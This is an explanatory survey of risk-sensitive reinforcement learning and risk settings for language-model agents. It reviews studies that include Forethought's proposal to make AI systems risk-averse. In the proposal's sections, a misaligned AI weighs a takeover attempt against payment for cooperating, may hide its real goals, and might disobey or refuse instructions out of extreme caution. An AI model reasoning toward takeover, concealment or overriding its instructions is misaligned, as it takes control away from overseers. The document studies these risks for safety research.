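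### When a cautious setting causes collisions

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, found a case where the risk setting had the opposite effect. They simulated a marine vehicle steering between obstacles by sonar, in water with whirlpools it cannot detect. The table gives the share of successful runs over 150 layouts at the hardest of three difficulty levels.

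| Setting at deployment | Standard training | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| $q = 0.25$ | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| $q = 0.50$ | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| $q = 0.75$ | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| $q = 1$ | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Uncertain weighting | not tested | 86.7% |

With standard training, each step towards caution made success less likely. With the new method, the vehicle at $q = 0.25$ collided or left the permitted area in 88% to 91% of runs, depending on the difficulty.

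Zhang and colleagues blame the CVaR rule, which at this level discards three quarters of the agent's return estimates. A second cause may be that the standard agent chose its actions by the mean during training, so it had not practised acting at a cautious level. At the easiest difficulty, the few successful runs at $q = 0.25$ under the new method took 146 seconds on average, compared with 34 seconds at $q = 1$. The vehicle may have kept turning away from hazards until it hit something or left the area.

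Their own proposal treats the right weighting of the quantiles as unknown. The new training method draws random weights for each decision, which start out very uneven and soon become almost equal. At deployment, the agent scores each action by the least favourable weights within a permitted distance $\rho$ of equal weights:

$$Q_\rho(s,a) = \min_{w}\; \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k Z_k(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k \log(64\,w_k) \le \rho$$

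Here $Z_k$ is the agent's estimate of the $k$-th of 64 quantiles, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. At $\rho = 0$ the score is the mean, and a larger $\rho$ allows more weight on the bad outcomes.

The operator therefore still has to set a number, and the values used in the tests imposed very little caution. The weights that correspond to CVaR at level $q$ are at a distance of $\log(1/q)$ from equal weights. For the marine vehicle, Zhang and colleagues chose $\rho = 0.005$ using separate test layouts, which allows only levels above 0.995. When $\rho$ is this small, the score is roughly the mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations, which here is 0.1 standard deviations. For normally distributed returns, CVaR at $q = 0.25$ is the mean minus 1.27 standard deviations, so the agent with the best result in the table was almost risk-neutral by comparison.

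Uncertain weighting also improved results only slightly. It produced six more successes in 150 runs than $q = 1$, which could be chance. In an indoor drone task, the success rate was 84.3% with uncertain weighting and 84.0% at $q = 1$. Most of the gain in both tasks came from the new training method. All the tests were simulations.

### Dangers outside the agent's model

No weighting of the quantiles can protect an agent against a disaster that is missing from its estimates. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a theoretical agent for this problem. An externally set parameter $\beta$ controls how much of its uncertainty the agent guards against.

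The agent considers many world-models, each of which is a complete hypothesis about the observations and rewards that follow its actions. It gives every model a probability and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. At each step it goes down the list from the most probable model until the total probability exceeds $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent then follows the policy with the best worst-case value:

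$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent assigns three models probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A new plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under them, while a familiar plan is worth 0.6 under all three. At $\beta = 0.95$ the agent considers the first two models, under which the new plan is worth at least 0.8, so it adopts that plan. At $\beta = 0.98$ it must consider the third model, under which the new plan is worth only 0.1, so it keeps to the familiar plan. A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious, but $\beta$ is a share of the agent's belief, whereas $q$ is a share of outcomes, and the agent is risk-neutral within any one model.

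Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act when its own worst-case value is 0, because all its plans then look equally bad and it would otherwise be as indifferent between them as an agent with an unreachable budget.

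Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. The designer first chooses a class of events, defined by how complex they are to compute, and a suitable set of world-models. Then, for any event in the class and any probability below 1, there is a $\beta$ that makes the agent at least that likely to go its whole lifetime without being the first to cause the event. This holds without anyone describing the event to the agent, but the event may still happen if the mentor causes it first.

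Until an event has occurred, a model in which it leads to ruin fits the agent's experience just as well as one in which it is harmless. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent takes the ruinous model into account and avoids the event.

The theory assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is one of its mentor-models, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. The first assumption is mild if the set of world-models includes every computable environment, but the agent is then impossible to compute in practice. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep the same properties.

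The guarantee can also make the agent less useful. It applies to any event in the class, including welcome ones, so an agent that will never cause the first chemical leak may also never be the first to try a better chemical process. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that it calls on the mentor less and less, but they do not prove that it will do better than the mentor. The theorem also no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it.

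### Harms outside the reward

Even with a perfect model of the world, a cautious risk setting does not protect against a harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose the earlier risky policy has its highest return raised to 15.1, while the steady policy still returns 8 or 12. Suppose also that the steady policy leaks a pollutant in every episode, and the designer set no penalty for leaks. At $q = 1$ the agent chooses the risky policy and does not pollute. If an operator lowers $q$ to 0.5 to be safer, the agent chooses the steady policy and pollutes in every episode.

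The reward can also be inaccurate for harms it does include, particularly when the agent learns it from human judgements. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* considers an agent that never observes its rewards. After each episode, it receives one label indicating whether a person prefers that episode to a fixed reference episode. An adversary can reverse up to $C$ of these labels over $K$ episodes. The agent maximises static CVaR, using a residual budget computed from its estimated rewards.

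When the agent knows the transition probabilities, the regret has a bound whose leading terms, ignoring logarithms, are

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{q}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,q}$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on how strongly a difference in reward affects people's preferences. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the cost of the false labels. Lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.05 makes the first term about 4.5 times as large and the second 20 times. CVaR multiplies an error about the reward of an episode in the tail by up to $1/q$. A cautious setting therefore makes the agent more vulnerable to false feedback about its worst episodes.

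Before each label arrives, the agent measures how uncertain it is about the combination of features being compared. If the uncertainty is high, it gives the comparison less weight, because a false label would have the most influence there. This limits how far $C$ false labels can shift the estimate, and the agent widens its margin of error by that limit.

The experiments used a two-step problem with nine initial choices and $q = 0.2$. With 20 false labels in 6,000 episodes, the weighted method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the type of attack. Without the weights, the same method's regret was about 5,400 to 5,500. A method that ignored the possibility of false labels sometimes had lower regret than either, but with 80 false labels, its confidence region did not contain the true reward in any of ten trials.

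The method needs a correct upper limit on the number of false labels and a list of features that covers everything people care about. If no feature registers leaks, honest comparisons cannot produce a separate penalty for them.

### Pressure from limited resources

An agent can have an accurate model and the right reward and still take risks its operator would reject, if its task ends when some resource runs out. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues analyse an agent whose resource level $b$ rises and falls with its rewards. If the level reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It can therefore never lose more than it has, and a reward of $R$ affects it as

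$$\max(-b,\,R)$$

The person or company it works for, called the principal, may have to bear the rest of the loss.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an assistant that talks to an impatient user and aims to maximise the user's satisfaction. The user leaves if the accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant has one reply left, and the user's accumulated satisfaction is 10. The table gives the value of each possible reply with the full loss and with the loss capped at 10. The researchers consider only the means. The last two columns apply a risk level of $q = 0.2$ to their numbers.

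| Reply | Possible rewards | Mean, full loss | Mean, capped | CVaR, full loss | CVaR, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%), −20 (10%) | **7** | 8 | −5 | 0 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | **9** | −17.5 | **5** |

The moderate answer would give the principal the best average result. The assistant prefers the very detailed one because it treats a loss of 100 as no worse than a loss of 20, and the loss of 100 is less likely. A static CVaR agent also becomes bolder after losses, but it is at most risk-neutral. The assistant goes further and accepts a lower true average for a better chance of a good outcome.

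Setting $q = 0.2$ does not correct the problem. At that level, the assistant asks for more detail, the safest reply, if it uses the full loss. With the capped loss, it keeps giving the very detailed answer until $q$ drops below about 0.11.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with few resources and many steps ahead will choose the action most likely to keep it operating, even if another action has a higher expected reward. With plenty of resources, the agent is risk-neutral. In one of their comparisons, the agent stopped choosing the risky action when the horizon increased from 100 to 200 steps. An operator could therefore change the agent's attitude to risk without changing its risk setting, by giving it a longer task or more resources.

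A heavier penalty does not help, because a reward of −1,000 is also capped at −10. The principal can instead reward the outcome of a safer action. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction would make the assistant ask for more detail. The principal would have to limit the bonus to low satisfaction levels, or the assistant might keep asking questions when it could safely answer. This remedy is certain to work only if some safe action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. The analysis also assumes a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly.

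### The cost of measuring a tail

An operator could catch many of these failures by measuring the agent's worst outcomes directly, but that takes a lot of data. For the original risky policy, with returns of −40, 0 and 15, estimating the mean with a standard error of 2 takes about 40 episodes. Estimating the CVaR at $q = 0.10$ with the same precision takes about 1,900, because the estimate depends almost entirely on how often the −40 occurs.

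*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reduces the simulation this requires when the simulator can start from any chosen state and action. The evaluator can then sample single steps instead of running whole episodes, but has to decide which steps to sample most. States that the agent visits often may have predictable outcomes, while a rarely visited state may determine how bad the worst episodes are.

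The method first takes a small pilot sample of every state–action pair and fits a model of the environment. It uses the model to calculate how each sampled outcome would shift the estimated CVaR. Let $\sigma_g$ be the standard deviation of that shift for pair $g$. The method allocates the remaining samples in proportion to $\sigma_g$, except for a small share that it spreads evenly in case the pilot missed something. A pair whose outcomes never affect the tail therefore gets few samples, however often the agent visits it.

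One test of the method used CliffWalking, a grid world in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, here with slippery ground. At $q = 0.1$ and 400 samples per state–action pair, the method's mean squared error was 41% lower than when the evaluator sampled pairs according to how often the agent was likely to visit them. It was 76% lower than with complete episodes using the same number of samples, and 18% lower than with an allocation designed to estimate the mean. To reach the same accuracy as complete episodes, the method needed between a third and a half as many samples.

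The pilot's results can also be misleading. In a test with ten pairs, the method's error was four to five times that of equal sampling when all the pairs mattered equally, and about a fifth when only one mattered. A rare disaster may not occur in a small pilot, and the method then gives too few samples to the pair that causes it. Bourigault and colleagues therefore propose a variant that averages the method's sample shares with shares based on expected visits. In the long run, the variant's error is at most twice that of the ideal allocation. The evaluator also needs a simulator that reproduces the real dangers, so the method does not solve the problem of changed conditions.

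One of their results applies directly to the choice of $q$. Suppose an episode yields the highest possible return $x^*$ unless something goes wrong, and the probability of that is less than $q$. The worst share $q$ of episodes then contains all the failures and some of the successes, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G] - (1-q)\,x^*}{q}$$

For a given $q$, this depends only on the mean, so if two policies have the same $x^*$ and both fail in fewer than 5% of episodes, any level from 0.05 to 1 ranks them in the same order. Lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.05 therefore gives the agent no reason to change its choice between these policies, though an operator may expect much more caution.

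### From a requested risk to a tested bound

An operator may care more about staying within a stated limit than about the exact tail. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues start with a safe policy already in use and a new policy that earns more reward but may be unsafe. The operator sets the highest acceptable expected loss, $\alpha$, where the loss might be 1 if the agent breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. This $\alpha$ limits the average loss and is unrelated to the risk level $q$.

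The method blends the two policies by capping the new policy's probability for each action at $M$ times the safe policy's, then rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^{(M)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\; M\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the situation the agent faces. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 10% of the time and the new one takes it 80% of the time. At $M = 2$, the cap reduces the 80% to 20%. The other action keeps its 20%, so after rescaling the agent takes each action half the time. If the risky action breaks the rule in 40% of cases and the other never does, the blended policy breaks it 20% of the time.

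In practice that 40% is unknown, but the agent has each policy's action probabilities, so it can reweight losses recorded under the safe policy to estimate the loss for any $M$. The method starts with the smallest $M$ and increases it step by step, stopping before the first value at which the estimate exceeds $\alpha$. Simply choosing the largest $M$ with an acceptable estimate would favour estimates that are too low by chance. Each estimate also includes one imaginary case with the largest possible loss, $B$.

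Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss in deployment is then at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $M$ changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example replaces another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.145, so the operator may get somewhat more risk than requested. The proof also uses exact weights, which are usually too expensive to compute, and the experiments relied on approximations.

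In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols in a task modelled on protein design. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method controlled this rate, and limits somewhat above 0.6 led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit of 0.6 is very loose for most safety problems. In another experiment, an algorithm chose training examples for a regression model under a limit of 0.2 and stayed within it on all three datasets.

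The operator can guard against rare disasters by choosing a loss that reflects the tail, such as the shortfall below a threshold $\eta$. For this loss, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula implies that an expected loss of at most $\alpha$ guarantees a CVaR of at least $\eta - \alpha/q$. With $\eta = 0$, $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the CVaR would be at least −5. A small $q$ would require a very strict limit on the expected loss. Prinster and colleagues do not test this use.

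The method needs a starting policy whose true expected loss is already within the limit, and the operator must be able to observe the losses. The guarantee covers the average loss across all the situations the agent meets, so it does not show that a particular action is safe for a particular patient. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. If the mix changes, the operator has to collect new data and calibrate again, or accept that the loss may exceed the limit.

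## Risk settings in language-model agents

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each response is an episode, and the return is a score from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Ordinary RLHF raises the average score, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes how to train one language model that takes a risk level $q$ as input with each request. Other researchers want developers to train the model to have a fixed aversion to risk that operators would not adjust.

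### A risk level inside the model

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the score is

$$G = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ comes from the reward model and the second term penalises the model for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In each round, the training program takes eight prompts and draws a level for each from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The model writes 32 responses to each prompt at that level. A small neural network predicts a threshold $\eta$ from the prompt and the level, and each response earns a credit of

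$$u = \eta - \frac{1}{q}\,(\eta - G)^+$$

The program uses PPO to make responses with a high credit more likely, and it gradually moves $\eta$ towards the VaR of the scores. This method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a separate threshold for each prompt. The model needs no residual budget, because the only reward comes at the end of the response.

With $\eta = 5$, responses that score 8 and 80 both earn a credit of 5. A response that scores 4 earns a credit of 3 at $q = 0.5$ but −5 at $q = 0.1$.

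The tail here consists of the worst responses to each prompt, and training averages the CVaRs over all prompts. If a model always scores 0 on 99 prompts and −100 on one other, the worst 1% of all its responses score −100, but its average CVaR is −1 at every level, so lowering $q$ gives the dangerous prompt no extra weight.

The level enters the model through a gating network, which turns $q$ into five weights $m_1, \dots, m_5$ that are positive and add up to 1. In the layers chosen for conditioning, the parameters become

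$$\theta_q = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} m_k(q)\,\Delta\theta_k$$

The original parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ stay fixed, while training learns the five sets of changes $\Delta\theta_k$ and the gating network.

The researchers compared three ways to give the model its risk level. The first changes only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The second changes the attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens. The third adds no parameters and instead states the level in the prompt and explains it in a sentence. The attention variant did slightly better than the output-layer variant, and both did better than the prompt. The attention variant added about 1% to the size of the smallest model and 8% to its training time, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests.

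### How closely the model followed the setting

The tests covered three tasks: completing film reviews in a positive tone, continuing text without toxic language, and responding safely to potentially harmful requests. Automatic classifiers scored the responses. Most results come from Pythia-70M, a tiny language model with 70 million parameters.

The clearest test varied the risk setting but always measured the average score of the worst 20% of responses. Higher scores are better in both columns.

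| Setting $q$ | Harmful requests | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8.42 | −0.106 |
| 0.16 | 8.55 | −0.105 |
| 0.22 | 8.48 | −0.108 |
| 0.26 | 7.85 | −0.113 |
| 0.34 | 7.12 | −0.123 |
| 0.46 | 6.12 | −0.156 |

From 0.22 upwards, bolder settings gave steadily worse tails, as an operator would expect. The small differences below 0.22 are within the variation between training runs. In one example with a larger model, a user asked how to poison their boss. The model refused at all four levels shown, but at $q = 0.8$ it added that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt.

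A second test used risk settings that did not occur in training and measured the tail at the same level as each setting. These are the scores for harmful requests.

| Model | $q = 0.2$ | $q = 0.4$ | $q = 0.6$ | $q = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model trained at $q = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
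| One set of changes, not five | 7.34 | 8.21 | 8.60 | 8.68 |
| Untrained model, level in prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

The CVaR of any fixed policy rises with $q$, so the rise along each row is not evidence of control. The main result is that the conditioned model almost matches the separate models. With only one set of changes, the gating network's single weight is always 1, so that model cannot respond to the setting, and it performs noticeably worse.

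The third row weakens the case for the method, though. An operator who used the most cautious model for everything would lose at most 0.06, well within the variation between training runs (about 0.2), so a bolder setting offered almost no gain on this task. The researchers justify higher levels by citing casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution can make a model less helpful or less varied, but none of their three rewards measures helpfulness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is over a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M, scored only 8.68 at $q = 0.2$. This suggests that a model can earn most of the available score by refusing politely.

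The film-review scores are harder to trust because two of the reported averages are inconsistent. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 responses, scored each one by its probability of being positive, and averaged the lowest 39 for $q = 0.6$ and the lowest 52 for $q = 0.8$. For a model trained at $q = 0.9$, they report an average of 0.69 for the lowest 39 and 0.89 for the lowest 52. No score can exceed 1, so if the lowest 52 average 0.89, the lowest 39 must average at least 0.85. Either one of these figures is wrong or the researchers did not measure the scores as they describe.

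The levels used in training also go no lower than 0.1. At $q = 0.01$, only about a quarter of 32-response batches would contain a response from the tail, so training for the rare, severe harms that motivate the method would need many more samples.

### Risk aversion that the developer builds in

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a different use of risk aversion. Its authors, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, want developers to train AI systems so that resources such as money and computing power have diminishing marginal utility for them. Each extra dollar would then matter less to the system than the one before. They recommend the utility function

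$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-aw}$$

where $w$ is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and a larger $a$ means more aversion to risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). It is a form of the exponential utility that Wang and Chapman found much quicker to optimise than CVaR. With $a = 0.01$, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth the same to the system as a certain $38, so it prefers a sure $40.

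The risk setting is meant to protect people from a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If it is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half of the world's resources for it to prefer cooperation to a takeover attempt, even if it fully trusted them to keep the offer.

With the utility function above, no amount of wealth is worth more than 1, so an attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it $x$ dollars, it cooperates when

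$$0.51\,\big(1 - e^{-0.01x}\big) > 0.5$$

which requires a payment of about $394. As a wage, at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day. If the system were 90% confident of being paid, about $81 would be enough. If it thought payment was less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would be enough. The deal therefore depends much more on whether the system trusts the offer than on how generous the offer is.

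Greater aversion to risk isn't always safer. Suppose the system could also steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At $a = 0.01$ it would still prefer the 51% chance of $394, but above about $a = 0.07$ it would steal. Lower values of $a$ raise the necessary payment but don't rule out a deal. At $a = 0.000001$ the payment is $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for the work of a very capable system.

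The payments might also lead a misaligned system to reveal its real goals, which it otherwise has good reason to hide. The system would get money to spend on those goals, and researchers could then study it.

### Why CVaR would not do the same job

CARA changes how much each amount is worth without changing the probabilities, whereas CVaR keeps the amounts as they are and leaves out the best outcomes. Both can produce the preference for a sure $40, and a CVaR agent has it at any $q$ below 0.83.

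The CARA system and the CVaR agent respond differently when the stakes change. With $a = 0.01$, the CARA system chooses an even chance of $1 over a sure 40 cents, but it chooses a sure $4,000 over an even chance of $10,000. It would even take a sure $70 over that second gamble. The CVaR agent's choice stays the same when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same factor.

This matters a lot for the deal with a misaligned system. Suppose a CVaR agent has a 50% chance of seizing everything if it rebels and a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates, and gets nothing if the option it chooses fails.

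| Risk level $q$ | Payment needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 98% of what it could seize |
| 0.6 | more than 91% of what it could seize |
| 0.5 | any payment |
| 0.2 | none works, because the agent is indifferent |

At $q = 0.2$, the worst fifth of outcomes pays nothing under either plan, so both have a CVaR of zero. A small payment secures cooperation only when $q$ is above 0.49 and no higher than 0.5. If the payment were certain, it would secure cooperation at any $q$ up to 0.5, but a designer could hardly rely on that certainty.

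Forethought also argues against rank-dependent rules in general, which weight an outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes and include CVaR. Agents that follow such rules can be open to "money pumps", sequences of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. A CARA agent avoids the usual money pumps because it maximises an expected utility. Its choices also don't depend on how much it already has, so it doesn't become bolder as it grows richer. A static CVaR agent's attitude to risk does change as rewards come in.

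### Objections to the proposal

A very powerful system might be almost certain to win a rebellion, and then no promise of payment could be a more reliable option. Forethought accepts this and replies that weaker systems will probably come first, including earlier versions of the same system during training, and that people could pay those to help with safety research. This seems reasonable, but it makes the proposal a temporary measure that works only if the research is finished in time.

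Payments could also help a system prepare a rebellion, or a rival could outbid the developer. Keeping the sums small helps here. A system already running companies gains little power from 10 cents a day. And if the system thinks the developer's $394 has a 51% chance of arriving and a rival's offer has at most a 50% chance, it will refuse the rival even if the rival offers the whole universe. The developer therefore needs a long record of keeping its promises, which may be difficult to establish because developers control most of what their systems see and people often make fake offers to those systems.

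Risk aversion might also make a system less useful, but a company can design payments to prevent this. Hedge funds do this to get traders who are cautious with their own money to take more risk with the fund's.

A more serious problem is that a CARA system might disobey instructions, because it gives enormous weight to very bad outcomes. In one of Forethought's examples, the system gives up a near-certain gain, however large, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of a large loss. If it cared about human welfare in this way, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raised the risk of disaster.

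Payment helps somewhat, because the system can spend it to make a disaster less bad. If the system is 50% confident of having money to spend in a disaster, it will tolerate an instruction that doubles the risk. To tolerate one that multiplies the risk by 1,000, it would need to be more than 99.9% confident. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and to aim for systems that follow instructions within set rules. The advice is sensible, but the payments are meant for cases where the developer has failed to give the system the intended goal, and so cannot choose which goal the risk aversion applies to.

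A clever system might also reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought replies that CARA has none of the usual logical defects. Many risk-averse agents accept a gamble if they can repeat it often enough, which gives them a reason to become risk-neutral. A CARA agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects all of them together, so it doesn't have this reason. The reply shows that a perfect CARA agent would have no reason to change, but it is weaker evidence about a language model that only roughly imitates one.

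### From small gambles to very large ones

Developers cannot safely train a system by offering it a real chance to take over the world, so they can only train it to be cautious with small gambles and hope that the caution carries over. Kristina Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2026 with the language model Qwen3-8B. They trained it on low-stakes choices using several methods, including imitation of 1,000 worked answers and learning from 600 pairs of better and worse answers. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

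In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model cautious without showing it any gambles in the test format. They wrote 12 "constitutions", lists of first-person statements that describe a risk-averse character and give the CARA formula with $a = 0.01$. The constitutions varied in the number of worked examples (zero, two or four), in whether they phrased the traits as descriptions or procedures, and in whether they listed values of the utility function.

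The training method is called on-policy distillation. The model being trained, the student, responds to open-ended situations drawn from a set of 960, such as decisions about personal finance or charity grants. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, calculates how likely it would be to write each token of the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, so that the student behaves more as if it had the constitution in its own prompt. The researchers used two Qwen models and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

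The test was a set of menus devised by Kristina Zhang and colleagues. In one item, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between these gambles:

| Option | Gain | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $28,000 (86%) | $70,000 (14%) | $14,280 |
| b | $890,000 (78%) | $70,000 (22%) | $678,800 |

For a CARA agent with $a = 0.01$, option a is equivalent to a certain loss of $69,803 and option b to a certain loss of $69,849, so the agent chooses option a. At these stakes the size of the gain hardly matters, and a model can answer correctly just by choosing the option with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. Success on such items is therefore evidence that a model is cautious, but not that it has the intended degree of caution.

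The results depended heavily on the type of model. The Gemma students made the cautious choice about as often as copies with the constitution in their prompt. The Qwen students improved early in training but then levelled off well below the rate of their prompted copies. On all four models, describing the character worked better than listing procedures. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

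Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" or by making the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such changes, the best student chose correctly 90% of the time on one Qwen model and 95% on the other, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the menus. On Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better. The Qwen comparison somewhat favours character training because it uses the best of 12 students.

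A separate test used gambles close to the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every item. This kind of error could undermine the proposal, because an overly cautious system may prefer to steal a small, safe sum.

Character training also had the unintended effect of making all four models favour near-term rewards more, though power-seeking changed little and performance on a general knowledge test stayed almost the same. The shift matters because Forethought suggests paying for alignment research later, once people can judge its quality. To be worth about $394 today, a payment arriving in five years has to be $633 at a discount rate of 10% a year, and nearly $3,000 at 50%. That is still cheap, but deferred payments would be much less attractive to a system that cared mostly about the near future.

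The students also became somewhat more cautious with another person's money. Dhoot and colleagues count this as successful transfer. Forethought, however, wants systems to be cautious with their own resources but to take whatever risks the user wants with the user's resources, so on that view the extra caution would be a side effect to avoid.

### Current models without this training

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measures the attitudes to risk that nine models already have. The basic method is to offer a model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of a low or a high payoff, and to vary the sure amount until the model switches. The amount at which it switches is the gamble's certainty equivalent, which the model treats as equal in value to the gamble.

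One experiment used gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value. The table shows how far the certainty equivalent was below the expected value. The last two rows give calculated values for perfect CARA agents.

| Model | Expected value $10 | Expected value $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
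| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| CARA, $a = 0.01$ | about 1% | almost 50% |
| CARA, $a = 0.000001$ | 0% | 43% |

Forethought wants models to become more cautious as the stakes rise, and the four most advanced models do. An operator who tested one of them with small sums would therefore underestimate its caution with large ones. At $10 million, however, these models are still much less cautious than even the less risk-averse of the two CARA targets.

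Successive OpenAI models have moved towards risk-neutrality when offered a gamble that pays either 20 tokens (imaginary prizes) or nothing. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure is effectively risk-neutral, because the sure amounts were whole numbers and a risk-neutral model would switch from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose the larger number, which would also explain why changes in wording hardly affect the answers of most of the newest models.

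Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by up to 1.46 tokens when the researchers changed how they presented the options, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as more stable than the others, but its figures show the opposite. The later Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

Five of the nine models also became more cautious when the prize was for a person instead of themselves. Opus 5 valued the gamble at 9.10 tokens for itself and 7.98 for a person, and Kimi K3 valued it at 9.60 and 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.50 in both cases. So some models already act on a guess about how much risk people want, without an operator setting the level.

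The main experiments use even odds, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

### Who should choose the setting?

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* offers no rule for choosing $q$. The paper notes that other fields usually take the level from regulation or try several values, and that work on energy systems often uses levels between 0.01 and 0.1. It also suggests estimating a level from people's choices, as Gagne and Dayan did.

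That approach fits the view of Mikaelson and colleagues, who cite Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024). On this view, a system serves its users best when its attitude to risk suits their goals, and it can fail them by being too cautious as well as too bold. The view is convincing when the user bears the losses. Someone investing their own savings, for example, should be able to choose a bolder setting than the developer would.

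The argument for letting users choose the risk setting is much less convincing when the losses fall on other people. A user who wants to poison their boss has no reason to ask for a cautious response, and the boss has no say in the setting. Users also have trouble judging rare harms. If one response in 100,000 is dangerous, most users will never see one, but a company that serves 10 million responses a day will produce about 100 dangerous ones each day. The developer has the data to choose a limit, and the public has a good claim to a say in it because other people bear the harm.

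A workable division would let the developer or a regulator set the highest permitted $q$ and let users choose any level below it. For medical, legal and emergency uses, the paper on the risk-conditioned model similarly recommends restricting users to a range that has passed testing, recording the levels they choose, and keeping separate safety filters and human oversight.

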